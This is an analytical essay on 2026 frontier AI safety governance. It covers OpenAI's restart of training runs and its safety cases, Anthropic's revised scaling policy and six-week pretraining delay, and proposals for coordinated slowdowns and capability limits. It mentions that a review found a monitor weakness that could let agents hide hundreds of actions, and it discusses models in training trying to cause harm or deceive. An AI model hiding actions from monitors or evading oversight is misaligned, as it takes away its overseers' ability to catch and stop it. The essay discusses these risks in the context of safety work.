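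Outsiders have little basis for judging whether the restart was safe. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, too late for public criticism to influence the decision.

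According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI can now halt a research model within 35 seconds of deciding to, and it requires an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent.

### A safety case for a model that is still changing

In September, OpenAI proposed a similar requirement, under which its frontier reinforcement learning runs could continue only with safety documentation in place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development.

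A safety case for a release mostly covers what users could do with a finished model. A model in training has no users, but it may be able to act through its tools. The developer would have to show that the model could not cause severe harm from inside its training environment even if it tried, or that monitors would catch an attempt early enough for someone to stop it. This argument also has to remain true as the model improves.

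How long would it remain true? Suppose a six-week run doubles a model's time horizon at a steady rate, and tests show that the monitors would still work on a model 1.25 times as capable as the one at the start. The case is then valid for:

42 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 13.5 days

The developer would need a new case roughly every two weeks. If reviewers took a week to read each one, the staff would have about six days to write it. Most of the case would have to be reusable, with only the test results changing between versions.

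In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on the older practice of safety-critical industries and call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. A safety case, as they define it, addresses whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition fits reinforcement learning badly, because both the system and its context keep changing. An OpenAI security engineer, quoted anonymously by InfoCom, said that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the company's training environments. A safety case that described each environment would be out of date almost immediately.

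OpenAI's new boundary rule can avoid this problem. If one boundary surrounds every environment, the company can make its argument about that boundary and doesn't have to rewrite the argument whenever a researcher changes a task. But the evidence for the argument comes from attacks by existing agents, and it becomes less useful once the model in training is better at attacking than those agents.

A case also needs a reader who is free to reject it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should decide which arguments are adequate. Without such a reader, a deadline every two weeks would pressure staff to approve the next version of their own document.

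### Why Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards for them, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3 of its policy. Anthropic now argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

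Anthropic also gives a political reason. It had hoped that when its models crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the test results were ambiguous, and governments moved slowly and became more interested in competitiveness. The strictest safeguards may be impossible without governments' help, so promising to wait for them could have meant stopping indefinitely.

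An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the commitment, which applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model.

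None of these commitments applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. They also require clear evidence of Anthropic's lead, so the company isn't obliged to wait if it can't tell how far ahead it is. In April, it added that it may pause in other circumstances too, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with other developers', and the risk across the industry is high, it must publish an analysis of the competition. If that comparison plays a major part in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

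Anthropic's own account of its old policy gives an argument for keeping the promise. The company credits the policy with pushing it to build ASL-3 safeguards, because staff had to treat them as requirements for a launch. The new policy replaces some of that pressure with public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments", so staff can miss one without delaying a model.

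### When a lone pause makes sense

The collective-action argument is strongest against long pauses. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the commenter RogerDearnaley imagines a company that thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a competitor builds it first. He concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet.

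That follows if stopping means losing the race, but a short pause may not. Suppose a pause would raise the company's chance of success from 80% to 90% if it kept its lead, and q is the chance that it would lose the lead. The pause is worthwhile when:

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q > 0.8

This is true when q is below one-third. A company with a lead of several months could probably stop for six weeks and stay below that limit, but not for a year. The limit depends on how much safer the pause makes the company's own model. If the extra time raised the chance of success only to 82%, the company could accept no more than a 9% risk of losing its lead.

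The calculation depends on the assumption that the company is more trustworthy than its competitors, and each competitor can assume the same about itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision to the industry at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for restraint.

### Anthropic's six weeks

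Anthropic has since delayed a model without waiting for its competitors. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its weights and to work on the model's alignment. He stressed that no incident had caused the delay. None of the conditions in the appendix clearly applied either, because Amodei himself says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

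Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is using the time to move well over 100 people from training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, with dozens already moved. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, and begun replacing outside software with its own. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Meanwhile, smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic is withholding some finished models from general release until it can detect misuse better.

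Outsiders may not be able to confirm that Anthropic stopped. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that the company may have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The timing fits this explanation, since Anthropic completed its latest unreleased model in September–October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough.

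The same critic also found the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, that it had chosen to delay a new base model by more than a month. This supports the claim that Anthropic changed its plans, but it doesn't show how much safer the next model will be. Embedded evaluators could check the start date and the use of the computers, if their agreement allowed them to publish what they found.

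Anthropic is also trying a partial stop on internal use. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though they may use it for safety work. If a new generation takes four months, a 14-day wait lengthens it by at most 11%. The actual delay is smaller because staff can keep using the previous model. Staff also have to decide which projects count as safety work, and better training methods often improve both safety and capabilities.

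### Proposals to slow down together

If every company slows down at once, none of them falls behind the others. Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in his September 12 essay, asking companies to limit the rate of progress so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. He wants embedded evaluators at every frontier company first, then common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The evaluators matter most for enforcement, since a company is unlikely to slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors have. Some kinds of cooperation would need government support because they are legally difficult.

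Others had called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks a slowdown is more useful now because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much. He says they could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks one or two extra years with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the value of a slowdown depends on what researchers do with it, and most of a pause called too early would have been wasted.

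Employees of frontier companies had already published an open letter asking for preparations for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Mowshowitz reports that this started a debate about when a slowdown would be prudent and whether to prepare for one. Preparing is easier to defend than slowing down, because agreeing in advance on how to measure progress and verify a stop requires little sacrifice and would be hard in an emergency.

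Altman backed Amodei's proposal and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that companies can delay a release without an agreement, but it is less relevant to the feedback that worries Amodei, which continues inside a company during the delay.

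President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes both. Each side suspected that a slowdown would help the other, but they have agreed on less demanding steps. The White House set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and its voluntary accord with American companies supports outside checks similar to Amodei's first step.

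### A legal limit or a limit on intelligence

In November, Amodei turned to legislation, proposing that a regulator set capability levels above which no company may train or deploy a model without adequate safety measures. The law could instead cap the computing power that companies use to raise capability, but he prefers the first approach, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A rule based on capability would stop only companies whose safeguards were not ready. It would also have the problem of ambiguous test results, which helped lead Anthropic to rewrite its own policy.

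He would add a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. If generations are four months apart, the wait would lengthen each generation by at most half to three-quarters. This would slow the feedback far more than Anthropic's 14-day period, and every company would have to comply.

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and they would raise that limit in steps as safety methods improve. Before each step, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against the risks of the next level, starting by showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing. UA.News notes that they do not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that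 broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons hard. Perplexity also captures little of the skill that a model gains later from reinforcement learning and tools, and Anthropic's old effective-compute trigger had the same gap. A limit based on perplexity could therefore miss much recent progress.

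Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that a market leader writes rules that mainly burden its competitors. A waiting period for powerful new models would delay the leader at least as much as anyone else, but expensive audits could well favour large companies. The accusation is a reason to examine whom each rule would burden, but it is irrelevant to whether the assessment cycle is falling behind.

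Others think the proposals are much too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping on safety research. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious, while the government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

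Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But his figures support part of Lifland's objection. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants one or two extra years for safety work. Without an agreement with China, American companies that slowed down for that long would fall behind, unless export controls or better security lengthened their lead.
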